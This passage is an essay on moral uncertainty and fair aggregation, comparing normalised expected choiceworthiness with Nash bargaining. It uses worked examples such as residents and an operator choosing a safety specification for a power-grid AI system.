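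Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a party's utilities from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation (sd):

equal variance: û(x) = (u(x) − mean u) / sd u

In the power-grid example as it stands, Bounded still wins under either formula. Both parties' utilities for the three specifications are 0, 8 and 10 in some order, so they have the same range and variance.

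The recommendation for Alice's evening does change, because with only two options each theory gives 1 to the option it favours and 0 to the other, however much is at stake. Dinner therefore beats the bed nets by 0.7 to 0.3, and it also wins under "my favourite theory".

Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's choice of the range was arbitrary, and Amartya Sen had made much the same objection to the version for people. One could just as well equalise the gap between the mean and the best option, or between the mean and the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives because each treats a theory and its mirror image differently. Equalising the gap between the mean and the best option, for example, gives more influence to a theory on which a few options are disastrous than to its mirror image, on which a few are extremely good.

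Their objection to equal range uses Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal range over all possible options makes the lie as bad as forcing ten billion people into agony, so Sophie must tell the truth even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%. Equal variance shrinks the absolutist scale relative to the utilitarian one, because the absolutist theory puts almost every option at one end of its range or the other, while utilitarianism puts most options near the middle. Similarly, equal range gives extra influence to stakeholders who class every specification as either fine or outrageous, at the expense of those with graded opinions.

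### The argument from equal say

Equal variance also needs a justification. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues appeal to the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions, which they call equal say. They make this principle precise in two ways.

One way is to treat a party's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A party that is indifferent among all the options has the same number in every coordinate and no effect on any decision. A party's say is then the distance from its point to the nearest point of indifference. The residents' point is (10, 0, 8) and the nearest point of indifference is (6, 6, 6), so their distance is √(16 + 36 + 4) ≈ 7.5. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone an equal say means giving everyone equal variance. But the result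 depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that a preference among these measures may come down to mathematical taste.

Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose that nobody yet knows how credence is distributed, and that one theory receives a tiny bit more. The extra credence switches the decision from option B to option A with a probability proportional to T(A) − T(B), the amount by which the theory favours A. By the theory's own standard, the switch improves the decision by that same amount. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average squared difference over pairs of options is twice the variance. If one counts only the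 chance of changing the decision, the argument instead supports equalising the average absolute difference between options. Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is the best of its kind.

The proof assumes that every option is equally likely to rank first before anyone knows the theories' credences. It also assumes that an option's chance of being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. The second assumption is tolerable for someone whose options arise from circumstances, but it poorly describes a city whose officials write a list of specifications, because they choose each item with the others in mind.

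Stuart Armstrong, who looked for a principled normalisation with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed.

MacAskill and colleagues raise a further objection. They recommend equal variance for theories with no common unit, but deny that it shows how comparable theories compare. Suppose one world has 100 humans and another has 100 humans and 800 animals. On humans-only utilitarianism, both worlds are worth 100. On a version that counts each animal as half a human, they are worth 100 and 500. Equal range shrinks the second pair of values to 20 and 100, so the theories no longer agree about the value of the humans. Equal variance distorts the values in a similar way.

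The same thing can happen to people. Two residents may suffer equally from a power cut, but one may also care a great deal about a river that the grid's dams affect. Equal range reduces her influence over power cuts because she also cares about the river.

Normalisation also magnifies small stakes. If all the operator's utilities on some true common scale were divided by 100, both formulas would scale them back up, and the operator would have as much influence as before. A party has no influence only if it is completely indifferent.

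### The options on the list, or all possible options

Both formulas measure spread over a set of options. Narrow versions use the options available in the decision at hand, as Lockhart did. Broad versions use every decision the person might face, so the range rule divides by the expected range and the variance rule divides by the square root of the expected variance. These expectations use the probabilities the person would assign before learning anything about the world.

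Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad versions, partly because narrow ones can produce a cycle. Let three theories rate three options as follows.

| Option | Theory R (40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every narrow rule adds up the credences on each side, as in Alice's case. B therefore beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 60% to 40%. If the columns were three groups of citizens, this would be the familiar paradox in which majorities prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Broad versions also allow a decision to matter more on one theory than on another. A choice about telling a lie may have high stakes for a Kantian and low stakes for a utilitarian, but a narrow rule treats the stakes as equal.

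Two of the three authors, MacAskill and Ord, tentatively take the other side in their book with Krister Bykvist. Their main practical reason is that nobody can tell where an option ranks among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that they are describing what makes a decision correct, which people needn't be able to calculate. That answer doesn't help designers, who have to compute something and can't list all the specifications that an AI system might have.

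A broad rule for people also needs one set of prior probabilities for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining people's preferences requires shared probabilities anyway. Harsanyi's sum does require them, but Critch dropped that assumption when he let the cake's owners disagree about its colour.

Equal variance also depends on how one counts options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories rate four options with an equal variance of 54. Splitting one option into two versions with no moral difference between them changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving every option a size, so that the two versions share the size of the original. Equal range doesn't have this problem, since repeating a number doesn't change the maximum or the minimum. For a list of specifications, somebody would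 have to decide the sizes, and it isn't obvious when two drafts are versions of one specification.

### Adding a hopeless option

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate a more serious weakness in narrow rules with the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. A cash-transfer project is worth 10 on both views. A leaflet campaign for veganism is worth 20 on the all-creatures view and 0 on the humans-only view, and a project to eradicate a disease is worth 15 on the all-creatures view and 9 on the humans-only view. With equal credences, equal range selects the disease project, with a sum of 1.4 against 1 for each of the others. Abdullah then receives a fourth application, to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in search of a migraine cure. He would never fund it, because it is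 worth −50 on the all-creatures view and 0 on the humans-only view. But it increases the range on the all-creatures view from 10 to 70, which shrinks the differences among the other three projects on that view. Equal range now selects the cash-transfer project, with a sum of 1.86 against 1.83 for the disease project.

The same thing can happen in the power grid example. Suppose we add a fourth specification, Blackout, which lets the system cut off homes whenever that simplifies its calculations. The residents rate it at −90, and the operator rates it at 0 because compensation claims would use up its savings. Both parties prefer Bounded to Blackout. The table shows the sums before and after adding Blackout. The equal-variance sums omit the step of subtracting the means, since that would shift every option by the same amount.

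| Specification | Equal range, without Blackout | Equal range, with Blackout | Equal variance, without Blackout | Equal variance, with Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 0.24 |
| Free | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| Bounded | 1.60 | 1.78 | 3.70 | 1.95 |
| Blackout | – | 0.00 | – | −2.16 |

Both rules switch from Bounded to Free. The residents' range has grown from 10 to 100 while the operator's has stayed at 10, so under equal range a unit of the residents' utility now counts for a tenth as much as a unit of the operator's. Under equal variance the ratio falls to about 0.11. Both ratios are well below a quarter, the point at which the sum begins to favour Free. A less bad option than Blackout would also cause the switch, as long as the residents rated it below −30 under equal range or below about −35 under equal variance.

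For Abdullah, this depends on which applications happen to arrive. Among stakeholders, it gives power to whoever drafts the list. If the operator's engineers write the candidate specifications, they can get Free chosen by including one that terrifies the residents and leaves the company indifferent. The residents could respond with a specification that would ruin the operator, worth 0 to them and −90 to it. Both ranges would then be 100 and Bounded would win again, by 1.96 to 1.90, but only because each side had submitted a proposal that nobody wanted.

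A party can also gain by lying under this rule. If the residents had claimed not to mind Blackout and rated it at 0, they would have got Bounded, worth 8 to them, instead of Free, worth nothing. According to Armstrong, any normalisation that always selects an option on the Pareto frontier is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator.

Rules that use no units can also be vulnerable to the addition of an option. The minority veto of Dong and colleagues removed Free from the original list. Once Blackout is added, the residents prefer only two of the four specifications to Free, and exactly half is not enough for a veto. The operator loses its veto over Strict in the same way. The version of the rule that Dong and colleagues favour preserves both vetoes here.

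To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier. Blackout is worse than Strict for the residents and no better for the operator, so it drops out of the calculation. Both ranges return to 10, and Bounded wins. They want broad versions to ignore options off the frontier as well. Blackout can also shift the fallback point in the Nash rule, and they recommend a similar remedy there.

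The repair fails if Blackout becomes slightly better for the operator. Suppose it were worth 11 to the operator, one more than Free. It would then lie on the frontier as the operator's favourite, the residents' range would again be 100, and Free would beat Bounded by 1.81 to 1.71. A drafter who knows the rule could therefore change the result by adding a small benefit for the operator to the proposal that residents fear.

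Discarding the dominated options also loses useful information. Suppose an improved version of Bounded is worth 9.9 to the residents and 10 to the operator. Only Strict and the improved version are then on the frontier, where the residents' utilities run from 9.9 to 10 and the operator's from 0 to 10. After rescaling, the residents' loss of 0.1 counts for as much as the operator's gain of 10. The two specifications tie under equal weights, and Strict wins if the residents have 51% of the weight. If the rescaling had included Free, the improved version would have won by 1.99 to 1 under equal weights.

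Finally, the repair makes each party's scale depend on what the other parties want. If a company that sells home generators joins the negotiation and favours Blackout over every other specification, Blackout returns to the frontier and the residents' influence over every other choice falls.

### Are people easier to compare than theories?

Comparisons between people have more evidence behind them than comparisons between moral theories. A night without electricity is worse for someone on a home ventilator than for a neighbour who sleeps through it, and we know this from facts about their bodies and from what each would give up to avoid it. The subtitle of Coakley's *Interpersonal comparisons of the good* (2015), "epistemic not impossible", describes this position well. The comparison has an answer, though it may be hard to find. It is much less clear what could count as evidence that one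 prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones.

Equal treatment is also easier to justify among people than among theories. Sepielli argues against Lockhart that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories that have a common unit. They still give other theories an equal say, to stay neutral about which theory is true. Among people, fairness can justify an equal say even when a common unit exists. Some people's preferences are so intense that an accurate comparison would let them decide everything, and a city may reasonably refuse to count those preferences at full strength.

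There are also reasons to think theories are easier to compare than people. Some theories overlap exactly, as the two versions of utilitarianism do in their treatment of humans, and the overlap provides a common unit more exact than any study of two people could provide. Misreporting is not a problem either. MacAskill and colleagues note that a decision-maker who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself. But if a city weighed its residents' claims by their reported intensity, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate, and the city would need independent evidence such as medical records or past behaviour.

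Comparisons between individuals seem easier to defend overall, but one of the two parties to the power-grid decision is a company. A company has no welfare of its own. Its utilities stand for profits, which matter to shareholders, employees and customers, some of whom are also residents. Comparing its 10 with the residents' 10 therefore means tracing who gains from the savings and by how much. If the city instead treats the company's preferences as basic, the comparison is no easier to defend than one between two moral theories.

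The city might look for something both sides value, as the two utilitarianisms value human life. An hour of lost supply is a candidate because it inconveniences the residents and costs the operator revenue. But an hour in January may hurt the residents several times as much as an hour in May, and cost the operator the same. The choice of hour would change the exchange rate, as the ages of Annie and Betty did, so the city would have to choose the hour openly and before anyone submitted a specification.

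## Maximising the product of gains: the Nash rule and its preference for compromise

The city could also stop looking for an exchange rate. The Nash rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them up, so it doesn't need one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write the weighted version like this:

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × …

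Here x is any option or lottery that leaves no party worse off than it would be without a deal, u₁(x) is the first party's utility from x, and w₁ is its weight. Its utility at the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties don't agree, is d₁. The residents can actually fall back on the old grid, which is worth 7 to them, but for now we set both fallbacks to 0, the lowest utility that any of the three specifications gives either party.

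The table compares the weighted sum with the Nash product when the weights are equal and when the residents have 90% of the weight.

| Option | Gains (residents, operator) | Sum, equal weights | Product, equal weights | Sum, residents 90% | Product, residents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Free | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Even mixture of Strict and Bounded | 9, 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
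| Even mixture of Strict and Free | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights both rules select Bounded, and the Nash rule still selects it whenever the residents' weight, w, is between 0.2 and 0.8. To derive the upper limit, take a lottery that yields Bounded with probability t and Strict otherwise. The residents gain 10 − 2t and the operator 8t. The logarithm of the weighted product is w ln(10 − 2t) + (1 − w) ln(8t), which would be largest at t = 5(1 − w). If w is 0.8 or less, this value is at least 1, so the best lottery yields Bounded for certain. The same calculation for lotteries between Bounded and Free gives the lower limit. Better compromises win over a wider range of weights. In a similar example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the compromise is worth 0.7 of each theory's best option, and it wins for weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

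The weighted sum has the same limits on the shared scale, but the two rules behave differently beyond them. When the residents have 90% of the weight, the sum selects Strict and the operator gets nothing. The Nash rule selects the even mixture of Strict and Bounded, which gives the operator 4. If some option benefits everyone, the Nash rule gives something to every party with any weight, because a single gain of zero makes the whole product zero.

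### Nash's axioms, for theories and for people

Nash derived his rule from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues adopt for moral theories. The unweighted rule is the only one that satisfies all four.

Pareto optimality excludes any deal that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. It suits theories very well, because if every theory that Alice takes seriously ranks one act above another, she has no moral reason to choose the lower-ranked one. Among people it is safe only if everyone affected takes part in the bargaining. A specification might please both the residents and the operator while overloading a neighbouring town's power lines. This problem does not arise for Alice, since any moral consideration she finds credible already belongs to one of her theories.

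Symmetry requires equal gains if swapping the parties would leave the set of possible gains unchanged, as in the power-grid table. Among people, this expresses equal standing, and a city that departs from it should justify doing so. But symmetry suits moral theories only when their credences are equal. Alice gives her demanding theory 30% credence and her lenient one 70%, so treating them alike would ignore what she believes. The weighted formula therefore drops symmetry and keeps the other three conditions.

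Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing an option the rule would not have selected make no difference to the outcome. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa doubted this condition in their 1957 book on game theory, because a bargainer's aspirations depend on the best result still available. Suppose that nobody can approve the system's actions fast enough, so Strict is impossible. The Nash rule still selects Bounded, which is now the residents' favourite, while the operator still gets 2 less than it would from its own favourite. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, replaces the independence condition and gives each party the same fraction of its best attainable gain. It would select Bounded with probability 5/6 and Free with probability 1/6, so that each side gets about 83% of its maximum.

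Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the point about aspirations has roughly equal merit for theories and for people. But people can manipulate the list of options. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the operator gains when somebody declares Strict impossible, and the operator's own engineers may be the ones who know whether it is. The Nash rule gives them no such reason to rule it out. Adding Blackout doesn't help the operator under the Nash rule either, even in the version the operator likes slightly better than Free, as long as the fallback stays the same.

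### What scale invariance throws away

The remaining condition, scale invariance, is that multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number should not change the deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate it with Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people harms them. She can divide her savings between a fertility charity (a share f), a contraception charity (c) and malaria nets (m). The value of the result under each theory is as follows.

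total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory's preferred charity received half the money, the effects would cancel out and the result would score 0 on both theories. With that as the fallback, the product of the gains is largest when Jane spends everything on nets, where it is 3 × 3 = 9. If all of anti-natalism's numbers were multiplied by ten, every product would rise by the same factor, so nets would still have the largest, at 90. Under MEC without normalisation, she would give all her money to the contraception charity on the new numbers.

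Scale invariance is useful here because nobody knows what would make a unit of anti-natalist value equal to a unit of utilitarian value. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a 1996 paper on software agents that negotiate, argues for it on the grounds that a fair deal shouldn't depend on whether an agent counts in dollars or in cents. That argument concerns only notation, but scale invariance also requires the same deal when one party's stakes really are a hundred times larger, because a formula that ignores units cannot distinguish the two cases. If two theories have no common unit, there is no real difference in stakes for the formula to miss.

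One person often has more at stake than another. Suppose the only options are Strict and Free. Free would sometimes cut the power to people on home ventilators, while Strict would slightly reduce the operator's dividend. With equal weights, the Nash rule treats this exactly like a case in which the residents risk only a few evenings of dimmed lights. The city could give the residents more weight because they have more to lose, but to decide how much more, it would have to compare their stakes with the operator's, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

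In return, scale invariance blocks the crudest way of lying, since residents gain nothing by claiming that every specification matters to them ten times as much as it does. They can still gain by understating the value of the compromise. If they report that Bounded is worth 4 to them instead of 8, the rule selects a lottery with a 5/6 chance of Bounded and a 1/6 chance of Strict, whose true expected value is 8.3 for them and 6.7 for the operator. If the operator also reports 4 instead of 8 for Bounded, the compromise looks worse than a coin toss between Strict and Free. The rule then selects the toss, and each side expects 5 instead of the 8 that honest reports from both would have given.

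Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* also lists complete indifference as an open problem. If Alice has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, that theory gains nothing from any option, so every product is zero and the rule gives almost no guidance. In a negotiation among people, anyone who is completely indifferent can leave. Alice could likewise drop the indifferent theory, but this produces the same odd jump as normalisation, because a theory keeps its full weight however small its stakes are and loses all of it when they reach zero.

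### Two opposed options and a lottery

When two parties favour opposite options, the Nash rule chooses a lottery between the two options, with the parties' weights as the odds. Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the rule's choice, so we can give each party a utility of 1 for the option it likes and 0 for the other, which is also its fallback. If the first party has weight w and the lottery yields its favourite with probability q, the first party gains q and the second gains 1 − q. The weighted product of gains is q^w × (1 − q)^(1 − w). Its logarithm is highest where w/q = (1 − w)/(1 − q), so q = w.

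Alice should therefore buy the bed nets with a probability of 30% and go to dinner with a probability of 70%. These probabilities do not reflect that the nets are worth 100 on one theory and the dinner only 10 on the other, or that the nets could save children's lives. Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than abstaining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Under MEC she should probably abstain, whereas under the Nash rule she should eat meat with a probability of 90%.

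Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about such verdicts. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man called George in front of it. Under the bargaining model, an agent with 10% credence in a theory that requires the push would push him with a probability of 10%. One of the three philosophers finds this intuitively plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as though a lottery would decide, but the agent then does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. In this case, the agent would not push George. The alternative also gives the agent a definite plan, which they regard as the purpose of such a theory.

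For a city, this repair defeats the purpose, because it can deny a share to people who have a claim to one. If the residents have 51% of the weight and only Strict and Free are available, Strict is the most probable result, so the operator loses every time, just as it would under "my favourite theory".

The lottery result also depends on lotteries being available. Nash assumed that the set of possible gains is convex, meaning that if two results are possible, so is every point on the straight line between them. Lotteries guarantee this. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* drops the assumption because its software agents choose among separate deals. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats fairness in machine learning as a problem in which groups bargain over their error rates, and it has to establish conditions under which the set of achievable errors is convex.

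Banning lotteries changes the results greatly in the power grid case. Strict and Free both have a product of zero, so without Bounded they tie whatever the weights are. If Bounded is available, it wins even when the residents have 99% of the weight, because it is the only option from which both parties gain. A party with 1% of the weight could then veto any option that leaves it at its fallback. The weights affect the result only if there is more than one intermediate option.

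### Averse to moral risk, indifferent to ordinary risk

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main criticism starts from the logarithm. Maximising the product is the same as maximising

w₁ ln(u₁(x) − d₁) + w₂ ln(u₂(x) − d₂) + …

The Nash rule looks like MEC with the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its choiceworthiness. Because of the logarithm, raising a theory's gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 4 to 8. People who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth avoid risky bets for this reason. Here the weights are the probabilities that the theories are true, so following the rule means avoiding bets on which theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion.

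Ordinary chance enters the formula at another place. Each u is already an average over the possible outcomes, and the logarithm comes afterwards. They show the effect with two acts, two equally likely states of the world and two theories with equal credence. Act b is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second, whatever the state. Act a has the same values in one state and the reverse in the other, so it has an expected value of 1.5 on each theory. MEC is indifferent between the acts if the theories share a unit. The Nash rule, with fallbacks of 0, prefers a, because √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 while √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41. (The 2019 draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, but the ranking is the same.)

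Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that this preference for compromise isn't prudence, using a donor who is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with improving animal welfare. Many people in that position want to split the money, and the Nash rule seems to justify them. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a numerical version. A donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If d per cent of the money goes to deworming, the donation's value is 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second, so its expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d. Under MEC, all the money goes to deworming. Under the Nash rule, with each theory's worst result as its fallback, the gains are 4d and 4(100 − d), and their credence-weighted product is largest at d = 60, so the donor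 splits the money in proportion to her credences.

But a lottery with a 60% chance of sending all the money to deworming and a 40% chance of sending it all to soup kitchens has the same expected value on each theory as the split, so the Nash rule is indifferent between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. If they wouldn't be, the rule recommends splitting, but not for the reason these people favour it. MEC can also recommend splitting when each additional dollar does less good than the one before, and Greaves adds that donors are just as drawn to splitting when their doubts are purely factual. The Nash rule doesn't support splitting in that case, because each theory already averages over factual doubts.

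Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, defends proportional splitting and isn't sure that he shares the intuition against the coin. He objects to the Nash rule because it recommends the proportional split only if both theories value money linearly. In his example, the theory that favours global health, again with 60% credence, is cautious about risk, so its value grows with the square root of the share that health charities get, while the other theory remains linear. If each theory's fallback is its worst result, the product is largest when the health charities get 3/7 of the money, about 43%, which is 17 percentage points less than they would get if both theories were linear.

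This matters more among people than among moral theories. People with little money tend to be cautious about it because a loss hurts them more, so the rule would give a poor party a smaller share of a sum of money precisely because it needs the money. The cause is scale invariance, which makes the result depend on how each party's utility curve bends but not on how high it is.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the Nash rule treats an act that will turn out either wonderful or terrible according to every theory as no worse than one that is safe according to every theory. This is less damaging than it sounds, because each theory's numbers come from its own ranking of gambles. If the gamble scores as highly as the safe act under a theory, that score already accounts for the danger. The remaining problem is that the rule builds in caution about which theory is true but none about how the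 world will turn out. It is hard to see why a single person with both kinds of doubt should treat them so differently.

### Coin tosses and the independence axiom

The same unevenness makes the rule violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, should not change how they compare, so someone who is indifferent between Strict and Free should not prefer a coin toss between them to either one. With equal weights, the Nash rule scores Strict and Free at 0 each and the toss at 5.

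The axiom is easy to defend for one person. If she is indifferent between the two results, she will be equally content however the coin lands, so she gains nothing from the toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, since any rule that truly differs from MEC must break one of the axioms behind it. They use the violation to show that the Nash rule is not just MEC with an unusual normalisation.

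The defence fails when there are two parties. The residents and the operator each have a preference between Strict and Free. The two options score the same for the city only because one party's gain offsets the other's loss. Tossing a coin gives both parties a chance of getting the result they prefer, which is a reason to toss it even if neither result is better for the city as a whole. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's ranking of lotteries satisfies independence, so anyone who accepts this reason can reject one of the assumptions that lead to the weighted sum.

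The logarithm also means something different when the parties are people. It expresses an aversion to inequality, because it counts the same gain as more valuable when it goes to the party that has gained less. There is no moral risk to be averse to, since nobody has to guess whether the residents or the operator are the true party. This attitude looks arbitrary in Alice, who has only one truth to find, but among people it is a familiar view of fairness. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, place the product between two better-known rules, adding up utilities and maximising the utility of the worst-off, and report that people strongly preferred its recommendations to those of the sum.

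### Drawing lots for a safety specification

If tests rule out Bounded, the residents and the operator, with equal weights, must choose between Strict and Free, and the Nash rule recommends tossing a coin. The arrangement is fair before the toss, because each side expects 5 and the procedure favours neither. Afterwards, one side has 10 and the other has 0 for as long as the specification remains in force. If the coin lands on Free, all the residents lose together, including those who would have voted against the toss. Alice's case does not raise this problem, because moral theories, unlike residents, are not affected by the outcome.

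One could instead judge the arrangement after the draw, by multiplying the two parties' gains under each result and then averaging the products. The toss then scores 0, since one party gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Suppose there is also a Cautious specification, under which the system does very little and each side gets 4. Averaging the products favours Cautious, 16 to 0, although the residents and the operator would both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. Judging by results protects the loser but can impose an arrangement that both parties liked less beforehand. In the two-act example, every result gives one party 2 and the other 1, so act a is no fairer than act b once the state is known. Act a's only advantage is that neither party knows in advance which of them will get less.

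Repeating the draw reduces the conflict. If the city tossed the coin every morning, each side would average close to 5 a day over a year. Choo and colleagues' idea of sending a fixed share of an AI system's traffic to each of two models is a lottery of this kind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar defence of coin tosses for donors, which is that if a large population tosses weighted coins, the total will be split in the right proportions. They reply that this solves a coordination problem, which should wait until we know what one uncertain person ought to do. The city's problem is one of coordination from the start, so their reply doesn't apply to it.

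Daily tosses are still a poor fit for some safety requirements. A fault on one Free day could damage equipment that takes months to replace, and a resident who depends on a ventilator cannot offset a bad day with a good one. A repeated lottery is easiest to defend when the harm on any one day is small, reversible and borne by the same people who benefit on other days. A single draw that fixes the rules for a dangerous system meets none of these conditions. In that case the city has a strong reason to look harder for a compromise like Bounded, which the Nash rule can select without a lottery.

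### Two verdicts, and a simulated negotiation

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt changed their verdict on the rule. In the freely available 2019 draft, they tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one that normalises the theories' scales. The abstract of their 2023 working paper also favours MEC. But in the abstract of the 2024 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, they call it an open question which of the two is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend a form of Nash bargaining, quote the article's conclusion that the approach is not obviously superior to MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior".

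The comparison between bargaining and normalised MEC is close because normalised MEC shares the advantages that made bargaining attractive. Neither needs a natural common unit, and adding a hopeless option doesn't change the result of either, provided that the spread in normalised MEC and the fallback in bargaining depend only on options on the Pareto frontier. The draft's complaint about moral risk aversion gives Alice a good reason to prefer normalised MEC. It doesn't give the city the same reason, because the same feature that is risk aversion in her case is a concern for equality in the city's. The objection from scale invariance hardly matters for Alice but is serious for the city.

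The discussion so far doesn't show what happens when many stakeholders negotiate, but *Bargaining Over Bias*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, simulates such negotiations over the fairness of an AI system. The stakeholders bargain over a "Fairness Debt Contract", which sets the largest disparity between groups that the system may show, the weight it gives to harm, and how much accuracy it may sacrifice. The paper compares four negotiation protocols and proposes a hybrid, in which stakeholders settle the scope of the contract by taking medians and then apply Nash bargaining.

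In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, the hybrid always led to agreement and a unanimity requirement never did. Total welfare was 4.06 under the hybrid, about 60% higher than the 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone. This may be because the Nash product comes close to requiring unanimity too, since a single stakeholder with no gain reduces it to zero, which is more likely with 20 parties than with two. Another advantage of the median stage is that outsiders can check it.

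The welfare figure is a sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the contract, so it measures the Nash rule by the rival rule's standard. A larger total could still leave a few stakeholders with very little, which multiplying the gains is meant to prevent. The figure also leaves out what the AI system would later do to the groups it affects. The stakeholders were simulated agents, so the results don't show whether people would accept the contracts or bargain in the same way.

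Medians also have a drawback when the parties are unequal in number. Bounded is the middle of the three power-grid specifications when they are ordered by how much control they leave to humans. If the residents hold 51 of 100 seats and each seat names its favourite, the median is Strict. A Nash stage limited to specifications close to that median might never consider Bounded, even though Bounded would win under the Nash rule alone with the same weights.

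## What happens if no agreement is reached

Without a deal, the residents would keep the old grid, which is worth 7 to them, and the operator would get nothing. The earlier Nash calculations for the power grid used 0 for both sides. With the residents' baseline corrected to 7, a lottery that yields Bounded with probability t and Strict otherwise gives the residents a gain of 3 − 2t and the operator a gain of 8t. The product of the gains is largest at t = 3/4, so the Nash rule selects a 3/4 chance of Bounded and a 1/4 chance of Strict. This is worth 8.5 to the residents and 6 to the operator, compared with 8 each under Bounded alone. Both sides value the specifications as before, but the residents do better because they have less to lose if the talks fail.

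### Why the fallback matters so much

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that the disagreement point rules out any deal that would leave a party worse off than no deal, and that it strengthens the bargaining position of the party that stands to gain least.

In the power grid example, we can calculate the strength of the second effect. Moving one percentage point of probability from Bounded to Strict gives the residents 0.02 and takes 0.08 from the operator. This raises the product of their gains if 0.02 is a larger fraction of the residents' gain than 0.08 is of the operator's, which happens when the operator gains more than four times as much from Bounded as the residents do. The same is true of Free with the parties swapped. With equal weights, the Nash rule therefore selects Bounded as long as neither side gains more than four times as much from it as the other. If the disagreement point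 is (7, 0), meaning 7 for the residents and 0 for the operator, their gains from Bounded are 1 and 8, so the rule shifts probability towards Strict.

The city's fallback is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to establish, whereas Alice has to choose hers. Suppose she chooses keeping her £20, which is worth 0 on the demanding theory and 6 on the lenient one. Dinner is worth 10 on the lenient theory, so the bed nets can have at most a 40% chance before that theory does worse than its fallback. The Nash rule sets the chance at 30% of that maximum, so Alice buys the nets with a probability of 12% instead of 30%.

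Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention another possible fallback, which is whatever is best apart from moral considerations. For Alice that may be the dinner. If so, no deal could improve on the fallback under the lenient theory, because dinner is already the best option under that theory. She would then go to dinner even if her credence in the demanding theory were 99%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that we should simply choose a disagreement point that makes the resulting theory satisfactory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe this as leaving the disagreement point a free variable, constrained only by whether the theory gives the right verdicts. This is a problem for defenders of bargaining, because a theory gets little support from matching our intuitions if we chose its disagreement point to match them.

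### Four candidates

One candidate for the disagreement point gives each party the worst value it could get from any option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. It need not be a possible outcome. In the power grid example it is (0, 0), although no specification gives both sides 0.

Another fallback is the random dictator, a lottery in which each party wins with a probability equal to its weight and the winner picks its favourite option. With equal weights, the lottery's expected value to the two parties is (5, 5).

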